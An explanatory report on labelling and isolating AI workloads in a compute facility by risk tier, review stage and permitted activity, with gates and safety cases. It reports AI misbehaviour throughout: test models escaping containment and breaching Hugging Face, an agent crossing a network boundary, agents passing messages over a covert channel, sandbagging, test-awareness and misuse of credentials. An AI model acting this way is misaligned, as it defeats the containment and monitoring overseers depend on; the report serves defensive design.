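# Separating AI systems by risk and review stage within one compute facility

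## Why one facility holds AI systems that need different protection

An AI compute facility is a site, or a group of linked sites, where a company trains AI models, tests them and runs them for users. At any moment, one facility may hold a half-trained model that nobody has tested, another that researchers are testing for dangerous abilities, a third that the company's engineers use to write software, and a fourth that answers questions from the public. These systems need different protection because a rule strict enough for the untested model, such as no internet access, would make the public one useless. Operators therefore label each system by how dangerous it could be, how far its review has progressed and what it is allowed to do, and they enforce the labels with barriers inside the facility.

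The labels apply to a *workload*, which is one job running in the facility, where a particular model with particular tools and safeguards does a particular task. One model can be part of many workloads at once. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tightened its own separation in the second half of 2026, after models being tested escaped their restricted environment in July and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

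### The parts of the facility

Most of the money goes into accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of multiplications at once. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A model consists of its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Accelerators multiply by these weights both to train the model and to produce its answers. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

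Accelerators sit in nodes, which are individual computers. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a node with eight GPUs, two CPUs, two terabytes of memory, some drives and nine network cards. Eight of the cards run at 400 gigabits a second and carry traffic between GPUs. The ninth runs at 200 and loads data and checkpoints. The weights therefore enter and leave the node through a different card from those the GPUs use to communicate, which makes it easier to guard the weights without slowing the GPUs.

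Training a large model takes many nodes, so a fast interconnect joins them. Thousands of GPUs usually work in lockstep, and a single late transfer can leave the rest idle, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), one slow node out of 63 stalls the entire job. A device that inspected every message between two GPUs in the same job would probably stall the job too, so boundaries tend to enclose a whole training job rather than divide it.

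The nodes of the 504-GPU cluster share a store of two pebibytes (a little over two million gigabytes), which they reach over a separate network. Stores of this kind hold training data, checkpoints and logs. Two jobs that never exchange messages can still use the same directory.

The scheduler assigns jobs to nodes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the scheduler at Reflection, a company that publishes the weights of its model Beam. Each job there has a place in one strict order of priority and requirements for the number and health of its machines, and it can lose those machines to a higher-priority job. The scheduler is part of the *control plane*, the software that schedules jobs and sets their identities, permissions and network rules, so anyone who can alter the control plane can alter every boundary that depends on it. At OpenAI, for instance, every research workload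 has its own identifier, and the engine that runs the model requests permission from a central service before it returns an answer, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

### From a model's output to an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* combines a model with software that acts on what the model writes, so it can open a file, which a model alone cannot do.

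Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The request goes to a serving process, which holds the model's weights in accelerator memory and computes a reply. The reply is text that names a tool and gives a command for it in an agreed format, perhaps to run the test again. The command has no effect until the surrounding software, called the *harness*, recognises it and passes it to the tool, which executes it on some machine. The result, such as an error message, goes back to the serving process as text. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a command.

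A model's commands can run on a different machine from the one that holds its weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system in which the model runs on racks of GPUs and its commands go to a separate fleet of *sandboxes*, restricted environments where code runs without free access to the host machine or network. A small resident program in each sandbox executes the commands and gives access to files. The fleet spans more than 20 clusters in two commercial clouds and four regions. It has to be large because Beam made over 100 million attempts at tasks, or about forty a second, during about four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. No staff could read at that rate, so any limits on the commands have to be in place before the model writes them.

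An operator therefore has to separately isolate both the serving process, which holds valuable model weights and doesn't need to run unfamiliar code, and the sandbox, which runs only unfamiliar code and should hold little of value. Even a perfect sandbox won't prevent a thief from copying a checkpoint out of storage, and a command can still reach a third party's server when the checkpoints are secure.

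The harness sits between them and is easy to overlook. Even where it never runs the model's code, it has to process the model's text, and a flaw in how it does so can let that text do more than the harness's designers intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute untrusted code and for software that an attack could compromise while it handles model outputs.

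Sandboxes also have a limit that stronger isolation does not remove. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works on the user's own computer, and one of its built-in settings lets commands write inside the project folder but blocks network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how a command can still cause harm within its permissions by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, even though each step is legitimate. In response, OpenAI trains the model to use its access as the user intends, in addition to limiting that access.

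### Why unlike workloads share hardware

Cost is the most obvious objection to giving each kind of AI system its own building, though doing so would solve much of the separation problem. Reflection's main jobs use 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack. The other two are spares that run lower-priority jobs until the main job needs them. At that ratio, Beam's 6,144-GPU pretraining run had 768 spare GPUs. Leaving them idle for the 21.9-day run to keep other jobs away from it would have been expensive.

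Accelerators are also hard to get. In January 2025, OpenAI set a target of securing 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity by 2029. It passed the target little more than a year later and was still adding capacity to get ahead of shortages, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*.

When machines are scarce, operators assign them to whichever job can use them. The developers of the Portuguese language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used the same two groups of GPU nodes for evaluations and for the later phases of training. They chose a group for each evaluation based on which was free and how large the model was. Alps, the Swiss national research supercomputer, serves many research groups and connects several types of processor through a single fast network. Its largest partition alone has 10,752 accelerators, according to *An Engineering Journey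 Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). At OpenAI, one team manages both the clusters that run ChatGPT and the clusters that train its successors, according to a 2026 talk summarized in ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

OpenAI reports that several jobs on one of its clusters do not affect one another's performance. This does not establish that the jobs are secure from one another, because a network can divide its capacity fairly between two jobs and still let one read the other's traffic.

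Money and scarcity aside, training a modern agent connects several different workloads. During Beam's reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs ran the model for every GPU that trained it, and the running copies repeatedly fetched updated weights from the trainer's memory. Commands went to the sandboxes, and for some tasks a separate model judged the results. An operator cannot fully separate these workloads without stopping the system. They also use the same datasets and *shared services*, meaning software that many workloads can reach, such as a package store, a name resolver or a log collector. A shared service saves each team from building its own, but it also connects otherwise separate workloads.

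### Three labels

OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. Adapting them consistently across thousands of jobs requires labels that both people and software can read, and three labels cover most of what is needed.

The *risk tier* is the level of danger that the operator assigns to a workload, and it determines the minimum protections the workload needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has something close to these tiers. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The framework grades the model, but a workload's risk also depends on the model's tools and access. The same weights are less dangerous with no tools than with a command line and a network connection.

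A model's *review stage* is how far it has progressed through the checks between training and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment to the company's staff, and external deployment. An early model may lack test results, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may also not have finished their safety and alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and keep to what people intend.

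A workload's *permitted activity* is the tasks it may perform and the tools, data and connections it may use. One workload might have access to a folder of practice problems and a sandbox with no network, while another might have access to all of the company's source code.

The three do not fit on a single scale from dangerous to safe, because they diverge as soon as a model goes into internal use. The model has passed checks that a model in training has not, but staff can now give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and the risk rises with that access. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes this at OpenAI. A half-trained model in a sealed sandbox can be less worrying than one in internal use. Workloads whose labels call for the same treatment can share a *zone*, a part of the facility with one set of isolation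 and access rules.

### Four dangers

Developers have worried longest about outsiders stealing the weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, published in June 2024, already described measures to protect them. Beam, whose weights Reflection publishes, illustrates how easily weights can be moved. Its 501.3 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about one terabyte. A single drive in the AMD node described above would hold three copies, and the node's 200-gigabit card could in principle transfer one copy in about forty seconds. An intruder who copied a closed developer's weights could run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall it.

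Staff can exceed their authority without malice. For example, a researcher who may run tests on an unreleased model might copy its checkpoint to another machine, or switch off a safeguard to finish an experiment sooner. OpenAI's remedies in 2024 included giving each person the least access their job requires and requiring approval from more than one person for sensitive resources, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

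A system can also act beyond its task. Business Standard reports that in September 2026 OpenAI discovered an agent in training had got through the network boundary from inside and reached an outside chatbot. The agent's environment should have had no internet connection.

Finally, one system can affect another. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how OpenAI set agents to attack its own defences, and some of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared processor. Security engineers call this a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. A workload that has secrets but no network access could use such a channel to pass them to one that has network access but no secrets, which could then send them out. Without the channel, both workloads would be fairly safe.

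A conventional cloud provider, which rents computers to many customers, already faces most of these threats. Outsiders want its customers' data, its administrators could abuse their access, and one customer's program might spy on another's through the machine they share. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists isolation between tenants, as the industry calls such customers, among the measures that advanced AI needs. It presents these measures as extensions of existing security concepts, but acknowledges that the scale and availability AI demands will take further research. Cloud isolation is also an imperfect fit because cloud customers seldom want a link between their systems, while an AI developer's workloads have one owner and pass data and weights to each other by design. Isolation between those workloads therefore has to allow for such transfers from the start.

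An agent that acts beyond its task is the case with the weakest precedent. Cloud providers already host hostile code, and much of their defense against it also applies here. But they can usually assume that a person wrote the hostile program or broke into an account to run it. In an AI facility, the operator started the job, gave it valid credentials and wanted it to run, and the harmful step may come partway through ordinary work. OpenAI's published measures have changed accordingly. Those in MPost's 2024 account cover logins, approvals and stored secrets, so they mainly concern people. The requirements OpenAI listed in August 2026 begin with isolating the code that models write.

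## How a workload is assigned to a risk tier and a zone

Before a job starts, the operator must decide how much protection it needs, using a rule that software can apply in ordinary cases. The decision depends on what the model can do, how it has behaved, whether its safeguards are on, which tools and data the job has, and how much remains unknown.

### The evidence behind a label

A capability test gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds. Some tests measure general ability, such as mathematics, and others measure a particular danger, such as how much more a model helps people synthesize a dangerous biological agent than a simple internet search does. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts convened by an Oxford University research group, that such results are only lower bounds. For example, a model that breaks into 12 of 20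 practice servers might break into 16 with better tools or more attempts. Ability is also uneven, so failure at an easy task does not rule out success at a more dangerous one. A low score justifies a low tier only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

Evidence about behaviour covers whether a model keeps to its task and whether anyone would notice if it did not. OpenAI calls the second property monitorability. A model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to. Two models that are equally good at hacking can therefore need different protection. Behaviour also affects how far testers can trust the capability results, since a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) will look safer than it is.

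Some jobs need the safeguards off, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack learns little from a refusal. The operator then has to assign the job a risk tier based on what the model could do without safeguards, even if the same model refuses such requests everywhere else.

Tools and data determine what a model's output can affect. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning, because these jobs combined strong models with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It left some other jobs that used tools unmonitored. The Hugging Face breach then began in a test, which was neither internal use nor reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning was sound, but it ranked broad classes of job, and a dangerous combination of model and tools could occur in a lower-ranked class.

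Uncertainty is the easiest input to leave out, because a missing test looks much like a test that found nothing. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how an operator can include it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. While still testing the model, OpenAI paused internal work on it that didn't meet its stronger security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It confirmed the Critical label on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have run for 25 days with too little protection. One case can't show how often such a precaution is unnecessary.

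### Why the label belongs to the workload

A workload's risk tier should depend on the model's tools and access as well as the model itself. Giving each model one label wherever it runs would be simplest, but it would ignore those conditions, which OpenAI includes in its description of Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI believes that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

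Caputo and colleagues similarly argue that tiers should reflect how an ability becomes a threat in use, including the skills of the system's users and the conditions around it. They are writing about society at large, but their argument also applies inside a facility, where the users are mostly staff and the system is surrounded mostly by other computers.

Theft is the best reason to label the model as well as the job. An intruder who copies the weights gets the same thing whether the job was a hacking test or a harmless experiment, so the value of the weights has to set a minimum tier for every job that loads them. A model label is also harder to evade than a job label, because an engineer can add a tool to a job after the operator has labelled it. To prevent this, the control plane can treat the job label as valid only for the configuration the operator assessed, so that any new tool, data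 source or network connection requires a new label.

A workload's label depends partly on its model's label. Beam's weights are public, so they don't need protection from theft, but a job that gave Beam an administrator's credentials for the facility would still need a great deal of protection.

### The assignment rule

A workable rule starts with three kinds of harm. *Action* is the damage that the workload could do to other computers, inside or outside the facility. *Loss* is the damage if someone took its weights or data. *Misuse* is the harm that a person could do with its answers. For each kind, the operator considers all the evidence together and chooses the highest level, from 1 to 3, that the evidence does not rule out. The workload's risk tier is the highest of the three:

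tier = max(action, loss, misuse)

An untested workload starts with a score of 3 in every area, and evidence can lower each score. Taking the highest score prevents a low score in one area from offsetting a high one in another. For example, a biology model might score 3 for misuse but 1 in the other two areas because it cannot hack anything and its weights are public. Its average would be about 1.7, which would hide the misuse risk.

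Within each kind of harm, the level has to reflect both severity and likelihood. For example, Caputo and colleagues say an operator might accept an 85 percent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one, but reject them at 95 percent and 5 percent respectively. They think numerical estimates could work for cybersecurity, where victims already report many incidents and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. They find severity much harder to estimate for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Where numerical estimates don't work, they suggest using written scenarios, with the top tier assigned if the full scenario could happen and lower tiers if only a partial version could. The July breach would help calibrate such a scenario because it was an actual escape that had a victim.

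Taking the maximum score ignores how losses add up. Suppose level 3 begins at an expected loss of $10 million, and a workload could cause $4 million of expected loss in each of the three ways. If those losses are separate, they total $12 million, yet no single score reaches 3. An operator can allow for this by setting the cutoffs lower than it would for a single harm, or by adding the estimates together where it has them. The maximum is still the better default because it works with rough levels, which are all that most workloads will have.

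### Too many high labels, and too few

If every untested system goes into the top tier, a facility that saves new checkpoints every day will soon have mostly untested systems in that tier. After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the job could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. As of August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move into environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that the restrictions were delaying research meant to make the models safer.

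Delay also gives staff a reason to understate a job's risk. Jobs placed in tier 3 by default need a fast way to move to a lower tier, and much of the evidence for moving them can come from sources other than a new test. Caputo and colleagues would begin classifying systems before pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, using estimates of their future capabilities. A tiny model trained on the same kind of data as a well-tested larger one could therefore start below tier 3. Removing a tool can also lower a job's score faster than debating the model, provided that software outside the workload enforces the removal.

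Operators should be cautious about treating an added safeguard as a reason to lower a workload's tier. If a sandbox moved a workload from tier 3 to tier 2, and tier 2 required only a weaker sandbox, the operator could then remove the protection that had justified the lower tier. The tier should therefore reflect the workload's risk without the facility's protections. The operator can then judge separately whether those protections are good enough.

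The opposite problem arises when jobs are each fairly safe but dangerous together. A shared folder can connect them as easily as a covert channel can. Suppose an offline job that sorts internal bug reports and an online job that fetches public web pages each score 1. If both can write to the same folder, bug reports could leave the facility through the online job, and text from the web could reach the offline job. The higher of the two tiers is still 1, although the pair should be rated 2 or 3.

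The remedy is to label connected jobs as one workload that has all of their tools and data. This works only if the groups stay small. If every job in a facility uses the same package store and log collector, the connected group is the whole facility, and everything in it belongs in tier 3. Operators therefore need to cut those links as part of labelling. OpenAI reports that it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and that it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network. If these controls work as designed, an operator can label each group without including the rest of the facility.

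### Labels for a model's descendants

Caputo and colleagues recommend repeating the classification at defined points, from before pretraining until after deployment. Training produces new, untested models between those points, so some of their labels have to come from the models they descend from.

A later checkpoint from the same training run should start with at least the scores of the one before it. Its abilities have probably grown, so an old test result cannot show that it is still below a threshold. The operator can instead label the run for the level it might reach before the next test. If a checkpoint comes close to level 3, the run moves to tier 3 immediately. A higher result should also apply to earlier checkpoints that were not tested. If checkpoint 9 tests at level 3 and checkpoint 6 was the last to test below it, checkpoints 7 and 8 and any copies of them also need the higher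 label.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities and may gain new ones, but the extra training can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. Its scores should therefore be at least as high as the original's, and it should get credit for good behaviour only if its developers demonstrate that behaviour in new tests.

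Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one. The new model may acquire some of the larger model's abilities even though it doesn't contain its weights, so it should start with the larger model's action and misuse scores until tests or its design justify lower ones. For example, a small classifier might learn from a frontier model's sorting of 100,000 documents into eight categories. If the classifier can output only the names of those categories, a short check should be enough to move it to tier 1. If distilled models always kept the larger model's scores, almost everything would eventually be in the top tier, because developers now train so many models on the outputs of other models.

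### Five workloads in four zones

An imaginary facility's newest model is very good at hacking and has closed weights. The facility has four zones. *Contained execution* has the strongest sandboxes and no route to the internet. *Weight study* also has no route to the internet and offers no tools. *Internal use* gives staff approved tools and a limited set of connections. *General service* has ordinary cloud protections.

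| Workload | Action | Loss | Misuse | Tier | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run that executes the new model's code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Contained execution |
| Cyber test of the new model without safeguards | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Contained execution |
| Tool-free study of the weights used in the cyber test | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Weight study |
| Reviewed coding assistant built on an older model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Internal use |
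| Old classifier that sorts public documents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | General service |

The training run scores 3 in every category because nobody has tested its latest checkpoint. The cyber test gets the same scores because earlier tests have shown what the model can do. Both run code that the model writes, and neither needs the internet, so the same rules suit both. Sharing a zone does not by itself permit them to communicate with each other.

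In the tool-free study, researchers feed the model a fixed set of texts and record its internal activity. The model cannot send commands, and the researchers do not collect its answers, but its weights are as valuable as they are in the cyber test. The study therefore belongs in the top tier and needs strict protection against theft. Putting it in contained execution would add the cost of sandboxes it doesn't use. Because the tier alone doesn't show which protections a job needs, the operator should also record all three scores. If the researchers later want the model to run code, the action score rises to 3 and the job has to move to contained execution.

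The coding assistant can read and change the company's source code, which is enough to keep it at tier 2 despite its review. The classifier belongs in general service only while its documents are public. If it handled confidential contracts instead, its loss score would rise to 2, even though the model would be the same.

### The companies' own scales

Companies built their published risk scales mainly to decide what they must do before developing a model further or releasing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a point at which a model's ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. They also include security for model weights and limits on deployment.

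OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds apply to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open unprecedented ones. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a danger to be measurable causes a problem for anyone separating workloads. In April 2025, sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication were research topics without thresholds. These behaviours are among those that matter most inside a facility, but an operator that waited for a mature test of each would have had no reason to raise a workload's tier because of them. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework.

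Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for different dangers, called *Critical Capability Levels*, so a model can cross one in cybersecurity without crossing one in biology. METR's comparison uses version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. These thresholds resemble the assignment rule's separate scores, but they apply to models and don't specify which sandbox each of a model's jobs needs.

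Anthropic's *AI Safety Levels* group protections together, so a model that crosses a threshold has to meet a higher standard for security and deployment. METR bases its description of them on version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around regular risk reports and safety roadmaps in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The older levels are still a useful example of a scale that sets protections in advance, but they no longer fully describe the company's policy.

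The Oxford memo differs from all three in starting with expected harm and treating an ability as one of its causes. It offers "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable" as possible tiers, each tied to particular responses. This approach suits workload labels better, because giving a job a new tool changes its expected harm but may not change the model's ability. It is also harder to apply, because a company can test whether a model solves a hacking task much more easily than it can estimate the damage from a particular job. Company thresholds are therefore useful for choosing a workload's tier but not enough to determine it.

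### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

The rules OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, come closest to a working assignment scheme. They attach different protections to different features of a job.

| Protection | Workloads that need it |
|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Any that execute model-written or other untrusted code |
| Strictest security | Any that involve Astra or cyber models, and all other cyber-related work |
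| Monitoring of training and tests | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model |
| Monitoring of all other use | Any use of Astra with tools |

The security rule depends on the model for Astra and on the task for cyber work. A weaker model in a hacking test therefore gets the strictest treatment, which it would not get under a scheme based only on model capability. The monitoring rules depend on both capability and tools. Under these rules, a study of Astra without tools would need the strictest security but not the monitoring required for tool use. The imaginary facility reached much the same result by recording separate scores.

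The requirement left gaps because it covered only training and tests for models at Sol's level, and extended to all other use with tools only for Astra. A Sol-level model doing practical work for staff could have similar access to company systems. OpenAI was already monitoring internal coding agents, but the new list did not require monitoring for every such job. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments of frontier models that used tools, along with most other internal and external uses. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. Both changes replaced judgements about individual jobs with a broader rule, but they also restricted some jobs that would probably have been harmless.

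The label "cyber-related" is also harder for software to apply than "executes code", because fixing an ordinary bug and finding a security flaw can involve the same files and tools. An operator would have to decide which of this work counts as cyber-related, and doubtful cases would again default to the higher tier.

### Biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories

Laboratories and nuclear sites graded their hazards long before AI companies did. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November with no named author, would have the government grade AI hazards too. A separate plan, which Senator Maria Cantwell released on October 7, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write risk-based standards. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the dangers her plan covers include autonomous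 agents escaping from secure test environments.

Under the November proposal, NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question.

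The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) biosafety levels. It ties protection to the model, but biosafety levels also depend on the procedure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC guidance let laboratories run routine diagnostic tests on patient samples at level 2, but called for level 3 to grow the same virus. Biosafety is therefore a better precedent for labelling workloads than for labelling models.

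Nuclear practice partly solves the problem of combinations. The Department of Energy categorizes a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. If it holds several materials, assessors divide each quantity by its threshold and add up the fractions, so several small amounts can together put the facility in a higher category. They may assess parts of a site separately if no accident could bring their contents together. Those parts are much like zones, and an AI operator has to meet the same condition before labeling two groups of jobs independently.

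Both comparisons are weaker on measurement. Assessors can weigh plutonium, but a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and there is no unit for adding one model's hacking ability to another's. Unlike a pathogen, a model can also analyse the barriers that contain it. OpenAI keeps testing its defences with its strongest models because barriers that held an earlier model may not hold a newer one. A known virus usually behaves much the same from one year to the next, while a training run can produce a more dangerous model within weeks.

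A government scale for rating models could give companies common levels, so that each doesn't choose its own cutoffs. But examiners who checked only the model's level would miss workloads that become dangerous through their tools, data or connections to other workloads. They would need to see the label on each workload and check that it was updated when the workload changed.

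## Review stages and the gates between them

A workload's labels have to change when its model reaches a new review stage. A model moves to a new stage only when someone with authority decides it should. That decision, with the evidence it requires, is a *gate*. At each gate, the operator can give the model more access, keep it at its current stage or send it back to an earlier one.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before each of three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The review covers the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees the process.

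### Six stages

Each of OpenAI's three stages covers situations that need separate decisions. Research includes both training and dangerous-capability tests. Internal deployment could give access to fifty engineers or the whole company, and external deployment could give it to a few vetted customers or everyone. Splitting each stage in two gives six gates. The table uses OpenAI's published checks and proposals where they fit and reasonable choices elsewhere.

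| Gate into | Evidence | Who decides | New access | What sends the model back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Safety argument for the run, results from smaller runs | Research lead, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | Accelerators, training data, offline sandboxes | An unexplained alert, or abilities beyond those the argument assumed |
| Evaluation | Test plan, attacks on the sandbox by a similar model | Head of safety and the sandbox's owner | Test tools, with safeguards off if necessary | Any action outside the test |
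| Limited internal use | Tests of alignment and monitorability, working safeguards | Safety reviewers outside the model's team | A few staff and approved company systems | A serious failure that the tests missed |
| Wider internal use | Record of limited use, new tests with added tools | The same reviewers and the head of security | Most staff and more company systems | More frequent or more serious alerts |
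| Limited release | Misuse tests, outside tests, alerts from internal use | Senior executives, on the reviewers' advice | Vetted customers | Misuse that the safeguards don't stop |
| General release | Record of limited release, published test results | Senior executives, with board oversight | The public | Harm that new safeguards can't quickly prevent |

A gate can come before training, even though there is no finished model to examine. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that work on risk is less of a burden if developers do it before the final training run. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards before proceeding, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Small runs can miss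 abilities that appear only at full scale, so the large run needs further checks along the way.

Because of those checks, training and evaluation overlap. Testers may examine one checkpoint while the run produces the next, but each test still needs its own approval because testers may give the model tools or remove its safeguards. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation, long before any release decision.

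In limited internal use, the model is no longer isolated. OpenAI might, for example, add it to the version of ChatGPT that its employees use. Before this stage begins, testers check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits, and replay records of past work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Staff who use Codex must by default run Auto-Review, which judges potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

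More testing comes before release. OpenAI uses automated attacks to check a frontier model's safeguards and publishes the results of its evaluations in a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also rechecks alerts from internal use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed. A limited release can then give vetted specialists abilities the general public doesn't get.

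Competition can shorten these review stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Automation can speed up tests but can't reduce the time needed to observe a model in use.

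### Why sandboxes matter less as access widens

A sandbox protects other systems by keeping the model away from them. That works well in training, where a model can practise on copies of files and imitation websites. It works less well when an engineer wants the model to repair the company's real build system, because the model needs permission to change the system the sandbox would protect. Safety then depends more on whether the model will use its access as intended, and on whether something will stop it if it doesn't.

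OpenAI therefore relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. It says alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm at this stage. It gives two reasons for stricter controls besides the models' unfinished safety training. First, researchers sometimes use models on a larger scale than the public can, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Second, training produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

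During internal deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After release, it adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across accounts. These system-level controls matter more as the number of users grows, since some members of the public will try to make the model cause harm. A well-aligned model could still help a user whose harmful purpose is not apparent from any one request.

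This shift creates a problem because alignment is harder to measure than a network block. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Fixed tests make it easier to compare models, but a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

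A model can behave better or worse in real use than in tests. OpenAI studied models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the scores helped to rank models, but an operator couldn't treat them as failure rates. If a gate depends on whether a model will misbehave once in a thousand sessions or once in a million, the operator needs other evidence as well.

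### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is an organised argument for why a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case must explain why test results justify the decision, so a list of results is not enough.

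Suppose an operator wants fifty engineers to use a new coding agent for twenty working days. The main claim might be that the agent is unlikely to do serious damage without permission. The supporting claims, each of which needs its own evidence, could be that the agent rarely attempts anything harmful, that a monitor catches most attempts, and that the agent's permissions limit the damage from the rest.

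If 50 engineers each start 20 sessions a day for 20 days, they will run 20,000 sessions. With one harmful attempt per 10,000 sessions and a monitor that catches 90 percent of them, the operator should expect two attempts and 0.2 undetected ones. Giving the same agent to 2,000 engineers for the same period raises those figures to 80 and 8. The argument for limited use is therefore not enough to justify wider use, even with the same model and tools. The calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every attempt, which would be false if the model misbehaved mainly where monitoring was weak.

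On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a goal because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover training data, the systems that grade the model, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would also set limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested, and exceeding those limits would block the run.

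OpenAI proposes that several senior managers, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each run's safety case, and that any of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but they may also feel pressure to finish the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and some technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which makes sense at a gate because a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model's behaviour.

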